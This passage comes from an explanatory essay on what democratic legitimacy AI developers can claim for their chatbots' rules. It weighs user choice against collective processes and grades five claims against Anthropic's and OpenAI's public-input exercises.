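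Tang made a similar case about social media in an interview with Jasmine Sun (*Doing DOGE right ft. Audrey Tang*), explaining that the first person to leave a network loses the most because everyone they know is still there. Tang compared the solution to the rule that lets people keep their phone number when they change provider. A chatbot user who switches may lose a long history of conversations and personal settings, but doesn't leave friends behind in the same way.

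User choice can justify a chatbot's manner much better than it can justify its effects on other people. A job applicant can't switch to another model when an employer uses one to screen applications, and neither can a voter targeted with AI-written propaganda. User choice also justifies little if all the leading models follow much the same rules.

These views are easier to combine than their supporters sometimes suggest, because people mean different things by making AI democratic. *Democratising AI* (2023) distinguishes wider access to AI, wider involvement in developing it, a share in its profits, and control over how society governs it. It treats control as the most important, because people might democratically decide to limit access. On that basis, users could choose a chatbot's style, experts could test its safety and elected governments could prohibit serious harms. A collective process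 would then set only the disputed defaults that users can't sensibly set for themselves.

### What a developer could claim

A developer can claim partial legitimacy. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) introduces the Democracy Levels, a framework for separately assessing how far an organisation uses democratic processes to make decisions and how good those processes are. A company could hold an excellent assembly and let it decide almost nothing, or hand an important decision to a badly run online poll. How much the process decides and how well it is run both affect what the company can honestly claim afterwards.

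The table grades five possible claims, roughly from the easiest to support to the hardest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Do the Anthropic and OpenAI exercises support it? |
|---|---|---|
| "We learned what people think" | Who took part, how the company found them, what it asked and where they disagreed | Mostly, for the people they asked |
| "Participants endorsed this" | Participants' approval of the final wording, after seeing examples of the answers it produces | Only in part: Anthropic's participants voted on statements that researchers later reworded, and OpenAI didn't check its final proposals with participants |
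| "Public input changed our model" | A comparison with a model that differs only in the public's rules, preferably by an independent tester | Yes for Anthropic's research model, but no such comparison is public for either company's commercial models |
| "People who took no part accept this" | A survey of outsiders who know how the company made the rule, with separate results for those who dislike it | No |
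| "Those affected have reason to accept this" | Good evidence for the five added claims, and an argument that they are enough | No |

A survey of outsiders can't establish that a company has justified its AI model's rules to them, because people may accept a rule for bad reasons or reject it because of a false rumour. A company could therefore have good evidence that outsiders accept its rules without having justified those rules to them, or it could have justified the rules without having evidence that outsiders accept them.

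Developers should also make these claims about particular rules, not a whole constitution. Anthropic can fairly say that participants in its research wanted a chatbot that is considerate towards people with disabilities, but not that they endorsed the constitution it published in 2026.

OpenAI can't claim endorsement for its position on tailored political content, because it declined a change that many participants supported. It could still explain what they wanted, why it decided otherwise and what evidence would change its mind. People who disagreed could then respond to its argument, which they might find easier to accept than a claim that the public had agreed.
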